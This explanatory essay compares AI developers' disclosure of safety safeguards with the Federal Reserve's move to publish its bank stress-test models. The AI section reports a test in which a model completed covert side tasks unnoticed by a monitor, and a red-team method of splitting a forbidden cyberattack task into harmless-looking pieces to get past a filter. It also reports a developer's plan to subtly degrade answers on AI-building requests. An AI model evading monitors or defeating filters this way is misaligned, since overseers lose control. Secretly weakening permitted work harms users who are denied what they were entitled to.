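# How much AI developers should disclose about their safety mitigations

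## Safeguards and the documents that describe them

Companies that develop advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use safeguards (or safety mitigations) to lower the risk that a model does harm or that a person uses it to do harm. They describe these safeguards in public documents, regulatory filings and private briefings. People disagree about how much the companies should disclose, because the same details can be useful to both independent reviewers and attackers. Suppose a developer writes that its filter stops people from using a model to plan cyberattacks. Outsiders have little reason to believe that unless someone independent can check it. Checking it requires knowing which requests the filter covers, how it detects them, and how often it failed when testers attacked it. Some of those facts would also help an attacker get past the filter.

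*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist, but that many of the key details are confidential and often should stay so. It proposes that independent auditors see the details and publish their conclusions. This is one of several proposed solutions.

### The kinds of safeguard

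Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent. Readers mostly need to know the rates and the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, reports results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave no harmful help in 94.67% of cases when testers reached it directly, and in 99.53% on the company's chat site, where standing instructions add safety guidance. On the chat site, it needlessly refused 0.34% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

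Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity has two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A second AI model then examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older and less capable model instead. A developer describing a filter has to say what it allows and what it blocks. For example, users of Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source. The developer also has to report both the harmless requests the filter blocks and the harmful ones it misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an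 update cut the diversion of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

Account monitoring covers many conversations by the same customer. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of groups it had observed abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse it blocked included cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). Developers might disclose or withhold the signs that set off an investigation, how quickly staff act, and what happens to the account. Monitoring can also affect refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to be more cautious about which requests it fulfills for users the company has flagged as potentially high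 risk.

Access limits determine who may use a capability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. OpenAI similarly planned to give a group of testers GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities before other users. When a developer limits access this way, it has to disclose the criteria for access and what the looser version permits.

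A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and weight security means protecting them from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filter, monitoring or access limit. OpenAI, for example, encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts who can reach them. A useful description of weight security states the main controls and which kinds of thief they should withstand (a lone criminal, a dishonest employee, a foreign intelligence service).

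Developers also run their newest models inside the company, often on sensitive work and sometimes before any customer sees them. Misalignment, meaning that the model pursues something its developer did not intend, is a bigger concern there than malicious users. OpenAI monitors all internal work in which an Astra model uses tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the job. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Readers would want to know how much activity such monitoring covers and how much it misses. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a covert side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts in one setting and 13.9% in another.

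### The documents and their readers

The system card is the best known of these documents. It grew out of the model card, a short note on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly, which researchers proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product rather than in the model alone. Developers still share no common format. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly keeps to model cards. System cards can now be long, with Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 running to more than 200 pages. They can also change after publication, and OpenAI amended the one for Astra on three dates in its first month. Some safety information has come late or not been published in a system card. *We need to know what's happening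 with AI* (Transformer, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

A system card covers one release, while a risk report covers all of a company's models and explains how their abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards relate to one another. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of mid-July and has sections on monitoring of internal use, weight security and sandboxing, which means confining a model to a sealed-off environment. Such reports are published with passages removed. Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, from its February 2026 report. In an April report, it gave two reasons for redacting text: the text would make misuse more likely, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to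 justify that.

Both documents refer to a published safety policy, in which the company states in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Readers can use the policy to hold the company to its commitments. For example, when OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use inside the company.

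Other documents are written for regulators and investors. A regulatory filing goes to an authority because a law requires it, and the law also determines how much of it the public may see. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that describes how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In securities filings, a company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks that could cost shareholders money, which for an AI developer can include a failed safeguard. Investors care about lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so these filings tend to discuss safeguards with little engineering detail.

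The last channel is the private briefing, in which a developer shows an outside evaluator material that the public does not get. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had several from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on a version of the February report with five passages that the public version lacks, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August report, METR's reviewers worked from the internal text alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

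These documents have several kinds of readers. Businesses that build on a model use the system card to learn what the model is unfit for and where to add their own checks, such as having a person approve the output. Researchers look for mistakes in the tests. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's testing that let an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o through. Investors and insurers want to know how likely a failure is and what it might cost.

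Legislators look for what a disclosure leaves out. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to ask which models and what period the review had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. The remaining readers are rivals and attackers, who are the reasons for Anthropic's two grounds for redaction. Rivals can learn from a description how to build the same safeguards, and attackers can learn what defenses they face.

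### Four things a developer can disclose

A single sentence about a safeguard can conflate what the model can do, whether a safeguard exists, how it works, and how well it works. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers all four for cybersecurity.

| Object of disclosure | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | With safeguards off, it wrote working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 trials |
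| That a safeguard exists | A filter on Fable 5.1 blocks potentially harmful offensive cyber requests |
| How it works | A probe screens all traffic, and a second model examines what the probe flags |
| How well it works | In about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, testers at the firm Trajectory Labs got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |

A figure for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. The Firefox result comes from the model without its filter, a version ordinary customers can't use. Anthropic gives no cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because, it says, the filter triggers throughout those tests and the product performs about as well as the older model that takes over. OpenAI has published tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. It ran these tests without the filters it uses in production, and notes that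 they measure only one layer of its defences.

A safeguard can exist without being switched on everywhere. Anthropic has had filters against biological weapons on its models since May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on conversations with its own contractors, of which there were about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader who knew that the filters existed, or even exactly how they worked, could not have inferred this.

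Users may also be unable to notice a safeguard in use even when a document discloses it. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of its 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building advanced AI models. One reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) quoted it at greater length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to degrade the answers subtly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, and AI researchers immediately protested. Anthropic revised the description within two days.

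How a safeguard works and how well it works are the hardest pair to disclose separately. In principle a developer can disclose either without the other, but an honest account of a failure tends to include some of the method used to cause it. The Trajectory Labs testers reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, they had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten produced a working attack, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. The account, which Anthropic published, lets a researcher judge the filter's limits much better than a pass mark alone would, but it also outlines an approach that partly worked.

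### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued over a similar choice for more than a decade. A bank stress test estimates how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, a bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. In the United States, the central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests the largest banks with its own equations, called supervisory models, which project losses on each bank's loans and investments. The result helps to set how much extra capital the bank must hold. The biggest banks passed the 2026 test, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. Banks have long wanted to see the equations so that they can check them and plan ahead. The argument for secrecy is that a bank that knows the equations can game the test by rearranging its business to score well without becoming any safer. The Federal Reserve (2026)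 chose openness in September, by a vote of 6 to 1 according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would weaken the test and the banks' ability to withstand shocks, as quoted in a Chinese report on the vote, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The dispute is useful for AI because it has produced years of rule-making, a body of theory, and data on how banks behaved once they could predict the test. The comparison is imperfect, because in banking the regulator writes the test and the bank may game it, whereas an AI developer builds the safeguard, usually runs most of the tests and writes up the results, and the people trying to defeat the safeguard are mostly people it doesn't know.

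## How the Federal Reserve went from secret to published stress-test models

### From loan data to a capital requirement

The test uses data on each bank's business and a hypothetical recession. Banks supply the data in regular reports, which cover mortgages and home-equity credit lines loan by loan, and the Federal Reserve writes the recession scenario. In the 2026 scenario, which was applied to 32 banks, US unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

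The supervisory model turns these inputs into losses. It consists of 21 smaller models covering loans, trading positions, income and the final adding-up. For most kinds of loan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the projected loss in each quarter is a product of three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

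The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying in that quarter. Loss given default is the share of the balance that the bank never recovers, and exposure at default is the balance outstanding when the borrower defaults. If borrowers owe $10 billion on car loans, 2% of them default in a quarter and the bank loses half of each defaulted balance, the loss is $100 million. The recession raises the probability of default because more borrowers stop paying when unemployment rises, and it raises loss given default because a repossessed house covers less of the debt when house prices have fallen.

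The model repeats this for nine quarters, subtracts the losses from projected income, and tracks the bank's capital ratio. This ratio is the bank's common equity (its ordinary shareholders' money) divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The calculation assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, because otherwise a bank could pass by planning to stop lending in a recession, when households and businesses most need credit.

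The lowest ratio in the nine quarters determines the stress capital buffer:

stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Dividends are measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5%. For example, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity has a ratio of 12.0%. If its ratio falls to 9.2% in the test and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.4%, its buffer is 12.0 − 9.2 + 0.4 = 3.2%, or $16 billion. Every bank must also meet a minimum of 4.5%, so this bank needs at least 7.7%, and more if it is one of the very largest. A bank that falls below its total faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, so shareholders have a direct interest in what the equations produce.

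### How a bank could game the model

Suppose the same bank holds $20 billion of loans that would lose 5% in a severe recession, and the supervisory model correctly projects this loss. The bank sells the loans and lends the money to a different kind of borrower. The model projects a 3% loss on the new loans, but they would actually lose 6%.

| | Old loans | New loans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss the model projects | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | down $400 million |
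| Loss in a real recession | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | up $200 million |

Ignoring taxes and income, and assuming both kinds of loan carry the same risk weight, the lowest projected ratio rises from 9.2% to 9.28% and the buffer falls from 3.2% to 3.12%. The bank can now pay out $400 million it previously had to keep, although a real recession would cost it $200 million more. If it pays out the full amount, it is $600 million worse prepared for a recession than before, even though its test result has improved. The new loans probably also pay more interest, because they are riskier.

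To do this deliberately, the bank has to know where the model is wrong. If the equations are secret, it sees its overall result and has to guess which loans produced it. If they are published, it can run any loan through the model and compare the answer with its own estimate. The bank doesn't have to intend any deception, because a lending department that treats capital as a cost will gradually shift toward loans that need less of it.

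Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, describes two quicker methods. A bank can window-dress, adjusting its balance sheet to look safer on the date used for the test. It can also buy temporary hedges, contracts that pay out in the test's imagined recession, even if it could not realistically keep them in place during a real one.

### From secrecy to publication

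Stress-test results were public from the start. In 2009, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury tested 19 large institutions because the public had lost confidence in the banks and needed credible information about them, as Barr recalled in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025). Congress then required the test by law and ordered the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of the results. The Federal Reserve also published the recession scenario each February. Banks could therefore see the scenario and the results, but not the equations used to get from one to the other.

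Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor who led bank supervision, defended this arrangement in a September 2016 speech, *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*. He argued that full disclosure would lead banks to fit their portfolios to the model's parameters and take on risks that the test captured poorly. He also used the speech to propose the stress capital buffer, which later gave the banks their best argument against secrecy.

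Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, was among those who favoured more openness, according to Hintze (2026). In 2019, the Federal Reserve released selected equations from its models, lists of the most important variables, and the loss rates that some of the models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could compare its own loans with the nearest hypothetical portfolio to estimate roughly how the model would treat them, but it still could not calculate its own result.

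Until 2020, the stress test informed the Federal Reserve's judgment of a bank's plans. The stress capital buffer took effect that year and made the test's results a direct input to a legal requirement, although the banks subject to it could not see the full calculation.

On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its models and scenarios to public comment and make the resulting requirements less volatile. 鲍 reports that industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Fed the same month for more transparency and a say in how it makes the rules. They complained that opaque models had led to volatile and sometimes unfair results. Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, later regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater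 Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published all of the models. The documents give the equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions and known limitations, and the reasons for each choice, including the alternatives considered. The Federal Reserve also proposed to publish the full documentation every year and to ask for comments on each year's recession scenario and on any material change to a model before using it. A change is material if it could move any one bank's projected ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points, in either direction. The Federal Reserve would measure each change separately, so several changes below the threshold could together have a large effect without being opened for comment.

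The proposed calendar protects one thing from early disclosure:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The test takes its snapshot of the banks' portfolios |
| 15 October | The Federal Reserve publishes the proposed scenario for at least 30 days of comment |
| 15 February | It publishes the final scenario |
| 15 May | It publishes the full model documentation |
| 30 June | It publishes the results |

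The snapshot was previously taken on 31 December. The Federal Reserve proposed moving it three months earlier because banks that saw the scenario first could rearrange their portfolios to suit it. The drawback is that the test then uses older data. The earlier date keeps banks from adjusting to the details of the scenario, but they can still adjust to the equations, which change little from year to year. A bank that reads the documentation in May can move its loans over the summer. Even the scenario is only partly protected, because the Federal Reserve also published guides to how it chooses the main variables and acknowledged that banks could use them to anticipate the scenario.

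In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Bowman argued that waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies in the models first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented. He wanted requirements based on the banks' current risks, and he saw the freeze as an early sign of the stagnation he had predicted.

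The final rules of 30 September 2026 largely follow the proposals. They also require the Federal Reserve to average the two most recent results of any bank that takes the test every year. If a bank's ratio fell by 2.8 points in one test and 3.6 in the next, the calculation would use 3.2. Averaging begins in 2028, so that it draws only on models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year movement in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

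The Federal Reserve also proposed to give banks some information that it would not publish. Its earlier policy was generally to tell a bank nothing about its result that it did not also tell the public. Under the proposal, a bank could receive unpublished details of its own result, such as its projected capital ratio in each of the nine quarters, as long as the other banks in the test received similar details about theirs. This would help the bank understand its requirement and plan ahead without revealing anything sensitive to its competitors. Although the models' equations are now public, the Federal Reserve was not publishing its internal checks of whether the models work, but it asked for views on doing so.

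### The case for publication

Bowman's main argument is about due process. In a statement quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025), she said that companies should face clear rules and that regulators should not shield capital requirements from public scrutiny. Banking associations also make a legal argument. A joint letter from several of them, published by SIFMA (2026), describes transparency and public feedback as critical for the Federal Reserve to meet its obligations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds anyone. An equation that decides how much capital a bank must hold works much like a rule, whatever the agency calls it. This argument applies only because the result is binding, and it would hold even if publication made the test somewhat worse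 at measuring risk.

Disclosure can also help correct errors in the models. Suppose a model projects an 8% loss on a type of loan that would really lose 4%. A bank with $20 billion of these loans has to hold $800 million more capital than the risk justifies, and it will probably lend less to those borrowers. If banks, academics and analysts can see the equations, they can show where the mistake is. Partial disclosure already allowed some of this. The Federal Reserve cites a successful appeal by Goldman Sachs, reported in October 2024, over the model for banks' revenue. It expects full disclosure to bring more and better feedback, which seems likely, but it has no estimate of how much more accurate the models would become.

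A bank that can predict its capital requirement can work out how much capital a new business line would need before entering it. The Federal Reserve suggests that less uncertainty might also make banks more willing to lend. Investors who understand the models could judge a bank's risks better and demand a higher return from a reckless one. Secrecy makes the test harder for banks to game, but it also shields the regulator from criticism. The Federal Reserve's economic analysis adds that publishing the models would give outsiders less reason to suspect the regulator of tilting them toward a result it wanted.

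Reducing volatility is a weaker argument for publishing the models. Banks dislike capital requirements that jump from year to year for reasons they cannot see, but averaging two years' results smooths the requirements even if the models stay secret. The Federal Reserve proposed averaging separately, in April 2025. Some critics also question the goal of making requirements more predictable. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", as Banking Dive reported.

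The Federal Reserve concluded that the benefits of publishing its models justify the costs. Its analysis lists the main dangers, including that banks could game the tests, but weighs them qualitatively and does not estimate how far gaming could reduce the banking system's capital.

### Barr's objections

Gaming is the best known of Barr's ten objections to the October 2025 proposal, and it gets worse when many banks do it at once. All the large banks now have the same equations, so the same loans will look attractive to each of them. If ten banks each made the $20 billion switch described above, their combined projected losses would fall by $4 billion while their true losses would rise by $2 billion. They would also lose the money at the same time and on the same kind of loan, which could endanger the whole banking system. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its analysis that risks could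 build up in this way where the model underestimates them. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams have formally derived the conditions under which a regulator does better by keeping its model secret.

A related worry is that large banks may invest less in their own models for estimating losses if the official model alone decides their requirement and they can run it themselves. Barr calls the result a "model monoculture", in which every bank has the same blind spots. The Federal Reserve's proposal describes the same danger, though it notes that copying the official model would be an improvement for a bank whose own model is worse.

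Barr also expects the models to change too slowly as banks invent new products and the economy runs into new kinds of trouble. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotel vacancies reached levels for which the commercial property model had no precedent, and the Federal Reserve adjusted the model in the middle of a test to get sensible results. Under the new process, it would have to ask for comments before making any such adjustment large enough to count as material. The Federal Reserve itself cites the official test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, as an example of a model that became outdated. The freeze of 2026 is weaker evidence than Barr suggests, because it was a single pause while a new system was being introduced. Better evidence will be how long the Federal Reserve takes to change a model the next time it has to do so quickly.

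Public comments may push the models only toward lower capital requirements, which Barr calls a "one-way ratchet". Banks have every reason to report errors that raise their requirements, but no reason to report errors that lower them. Academics and public-interest groups could report the errors that banks leave out, but they have much less money at stake and fewer staff to read the documentation. The Federal Reserve has to respond to comments but doesn't have to agree with them, and on at least one point the final rules make the test more demanding. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The 2025 proposal had asked for comments on the idea of using multiple crashes. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports Bowman as saying that comments led to two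 new provisions in the final framework. The ratchet is therefore a tendency that a determined regulator can resist, though it is harder to say whether the Federal Reserve will do so for years under pressure from the banks.

Barr expects predictable requirements to reduce the capital banks hold, even if no bank games the test. Banks hold more capital than they are required to, partly as insurance against a bad test result. The bank in the example needs 7.7% and has 12.0%. If it can calculate next year's requirement in advance, it needs less insurance and can pay more of the difference to shareholders. Supporters of publication see easier planning as a benefit, but the capital paid out would also have absorbed losses in a real recession.

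Publication cannot be undone. The Federal Reserve released the full documentation of its models on the same day it asked for comment on whether to release it. Barr argued that it should have asked first, because comments could no longer persuade it to keep the models secret. He acknowledged that a published model is no longer useful to a bank trying to game the test once the Federal Reserve has replaced it with a materially different one. However, the new rules slow such replacements and require the Federal Reserve to publish the new model too. An AI developer that describes its filter in detail can't take the description back either, but it can replace the filter without asking anyone and need not describe the new one.

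### What the $115 billion measures

The October 2025 proposal changed the models as well as publishing them. To support part of his case, Barr calculated that banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher if the new models for loan losses, market losses and operational losses (such as those from fraud, lawsuits and system failures) had been used in 2024 or 2025. That is approximately $115 billion of capital across the banks.

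The Federal Reserve gives a much smaller figure of 29 basis points. The two figures are compatible because Barr counted three groups of models that became more lenient, while the Federal Reserve also counted a new revenue model that became stricter and offset most of the difference. The Federal Reserve estimates that the changes overall would lower stress capital buffers by about 23 basis points, or 2.2% of the capital that banks must hold. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies partly on the banking industry's own estimates of income and expenses, and banks will have a reason to make these estimates more optimistic.

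Both figures come from running the new equations on portfolios that the banks had put together before they could see those equations. They therefore measure the effect of changing the model while portfolios stay the same, not the effect of gaming. The loss from gaming would appear only later, as banks moved toward whatever the published model underestimates, and the test would not capture it because the projected losses would fall. The figures also don't measure the effect of publication itself, since the Federal Reserve could have adopted the same lenient models in secret. They are relevant to the dispute mainly because Barr thinks that public comment will produce more changes of the same kind.

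The effect of the test also depends on the rest of the capital rules. Governor Michael Barr voted against a separate package of proposals in March, partly because of how it and the stress-test changes would together affect capital (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*).

### Separating the test from the requirement

Rather than return to the old system, Barr would stop using the test to set binding requirements, raise the minimum capital that banks must hold, and let supervisors deal with risks specific to individual banks, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The models could then stay secret and change quickly. Banks would also gain less from gaming them, because a better result would no longer directly reduce their capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now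 at the think tank Better Markets, favours a similar approach, in which supervisors use a flexible test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Barr would keep the models secret but make their results nonbinding. This would answer much of the due-process complaint, because the legal difficulty came from combining secrecy with a binding result, and a model that binds no one does not need the same public procedure. The Federal Reserve chose instead to keep the results binding and disclose the models.

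His alternative has drawbacks. Under the present system, a bank whose ratio falls by six points in the test must hold much more capital than one whose ratio falls by two. With a fixed buffer, both would hold the same, so the safer bank would hold more than it needs or the riskier one too little. Supervisors could demand more from the riskier bank, but outsiders could not check their private judgments, and banks would probably object to those too. A test with no automatic consequence is also easier for a bank to ignore. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, said that Barr's plan would abandon the move toward transparency. She called it poor policy and inconsistent with both the law and the commitments the Board had made to a federal court.

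## A formal model of revealing or hiding the test

Neither Barr nor the Federal Reserve has quantified how much banks would game a published test. Economic theory can't either, but it can show what the choice between secrecy and publication depends on. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh two problems against each other. Banks will game the regulator's model if they know it, but if they don't, they may turn down investments that would be good for society because they are afraid of failing the test.

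### The bank, the regulator and the pass mark

A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, w, but the regulator does not. The regulator's model gives the risky asset a score, which tends to be higher when w is higher but is often wrong. Before the bank chooses, the regulator announces a pass mark, which could stand for a minimum capital requirement. The bank always passes if it holds the safe asset, but if it holds the risky one, it passes only if the score reaches the mark. If it fails, it has to swap the risky asset for the safe one and bear a cost, c, such as a fall in its share price.

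The bank's payoff, u, is what it gains by holding the risky asset instead of the safe one, if it passes the test. Society's payoff, v, is what everyone together gains. The bank prefers the risky asset for any w, but society prefers it only when w is high enough, because other people bear part of the damage when a bank gets into trouble.

Leitner and Williams (2020), a draft of the same paper, give an example with formulas. The safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and w, which is less than $1, in a crisis. A crisis has probability p. If the bank ends up with less than $1, the rest of society loses L, perhaps because the bank can't pay its debts and the trouble spreads. Then:

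u = 2(1 − p) + pw − 1

v = u − pL

Suppose p is 0.2 and L is 3.5. Then u = 0.6 + 0.2w and v = 0.2w − 0.1, so the asset is good for society only when w is at least 0.5. The bank gains 0.72 from a good asset with w = 0.6 and 0.68 from a bad one with w = 0.4, so it has little reason to prefer the good one. Society gains 0.02 from the good asset and loses 0.02 on the bad one.

The regulator's model can tell these assets apart only roughly. Suppose it scores them as follows:

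| Score | Good asset (w = 0.6) | Bad asset (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 55% | 35% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 30% | 50% |

A hard test passes only high scores, so the good asset has a 0.55 probability of passing and the bad one 0.35. An easy test also passes middle scores, which raises the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.50.

### What the bank does

If the regulator publishes its model, the bank can work out the score before it invests. When the score is a pass, the bank buys the asset even at w = 0.4, because it gains 0.68 and runs no risk of failing. When the score is a fail, it buys the safe asset. Its own knowledge of w affects neither decision, which is what gaming means in the theory.

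If the model is secret, the bank knows only its chance of passing, q. It invests if the expected gain covers the expected cost of failing:

q × u ≥ (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q ≥ c / (u + c)

With c = 1, the bank needs at least a 0.58 chance of passing to buy the good asset and 0.60 to buy the bad one. Under the hard test, the chances are 0.55 and 0.35, so the bank buys neither and society loses the good investment. Under the easy test, they are 0.70 and 0.50, so the bank buys only the good asset.

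Suppose the bank is equally likely to come across either asset. Society's average gain per $100 of investment is then:

| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Secret model | 0 | 70 cents |

The 70 cents come from a good asset that appears half the time, passes 70% of the time and is worth $2 to society. If the regulator publishes its model, the bank also buys bad assets whenever they pass, and the losses on them cancel most of the gain. A regulator should therefore publish its model if it must use the hard test, and keep it secret if it can switch to the easy one.

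### When secrecy is better, and when it isn't

This reversal is one case of a general result. If the regulator can set the pass mark freely, and fear of failing affects what the bank does, secrecy always beats full publication. Secrecy makes the bank use what it knows about the asset, while an easier test keeps the bank from becoming too cautious and passes good assets more often. A regulator that has published its model gains much less from moving the pass mark, because the bank will game the test wherever the mark is.

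Even with the best secret test, the bank still buys some assets that are slightly bad for society, and the regulator sometimes fails an asset it would rather have passed. If the regulator could make the penalty for failing the test enormous, it could reveal nothing about the test, pass almost every asset and come close to the ideal outcome, but real regulators don't have that much control over the penalty.

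Some policymakers, including Tarullo, had suggested that if the Federal Reserve published its models, it would have to raise capital requirements materially to make up for gaming. Leitner and Williams find this only partly right. A bank that loses little by failing a secret test will take a chance on it unless the test is very hard, so the best pass mark can be lower for a published model than for a secret one.

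Secrecy can do worse than publication when banks differ greatly and all face the same pass mark. In the example, a reckless bank with c = 0.2 invests whenever its chance of passing is above about 0.23, so it buys both assets under either test. A cautious bank with c = 3 needs a chance of more than 0.8 and buys neither. Society gains 20 cents per $100 from the reckless bank and nothing from the cautious one, an average of 10 cents. If the regulator passed everyone, the cautious bank would invest too, but both banks would then buy every asset, good or bad, and the average gain would be zero. Publication yields 20 cents from each bank, because a bank that knows its result has no reason to fear failing. The general result also requires the regulator's model to be reasonably accurate, since a published model in effect determines whether the bank invests.

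The Federal Reserve applies the same minimum ratio and the same equations to every bank in its test, so this exception may fit its situation better than the main result does. It is hard to know, because nobody can easily measure how much each bank's managers fear a bad result. Leitner and Williams have shifted their emphasis over time, so either side of the Federal Reserve's dispute could quote them. In an early version of the paper, they set out to correct the conventional wisdom that models should be secret, and they put uncertainty about banks' characteristics near the front of their argument. In the published version, they stress that an easier test can cure the excessive caution that secrecy causes.

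### Revealing part of the answer

A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows about banks' scores. Take a bank with c = 0.3, which buys an asset only if the chance of passing is at least about 30%. Under full secrecy, it buys both assets with either the hard or the easy test, and society gains 20 cents. Suppose instead that the regulator uses the easy test, promises to announce every high score, and otherwise stays silent. After an announcement, the bank knows it will pass and games the test as before. After silence, it knows the score is middle or low. The good asset then has a 33% chance of passing and the bad asset 23%, so the bank buys only the good one, and society's gain rises to 35 cents.

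In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University article for non-specialists, Leitner and Williams compare the announcement to a green light. The announcement helps because the bank becomes more careful when the light stays off, but the bank games the test when the light is on. According to the published paper, partial disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage. A large appetite has the same effect as a small loss from failing, because the bank's decision depends only on the ratio of c to u. Secrecy could then restrain the bank only with a very hard test, which would turn away many good investments. When shortfalls do little damage, the gaming that follows a green light does little harm.

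If the regulator can't ease a test that is too hard, it can instead warn banks about some of the assets that will fail. In the earlier example with c = 1 and the hard test, the regulator could give a warning for half of the low scores. A bank that hears no warning then has a 65% chance of passing with the good asset and a 47% chance with the bad one. It buys only the good asset, and society gains 55 cents instead of nothing. So full publication may not be the best remedy for excessive caution, even when the pass mark is fixed.

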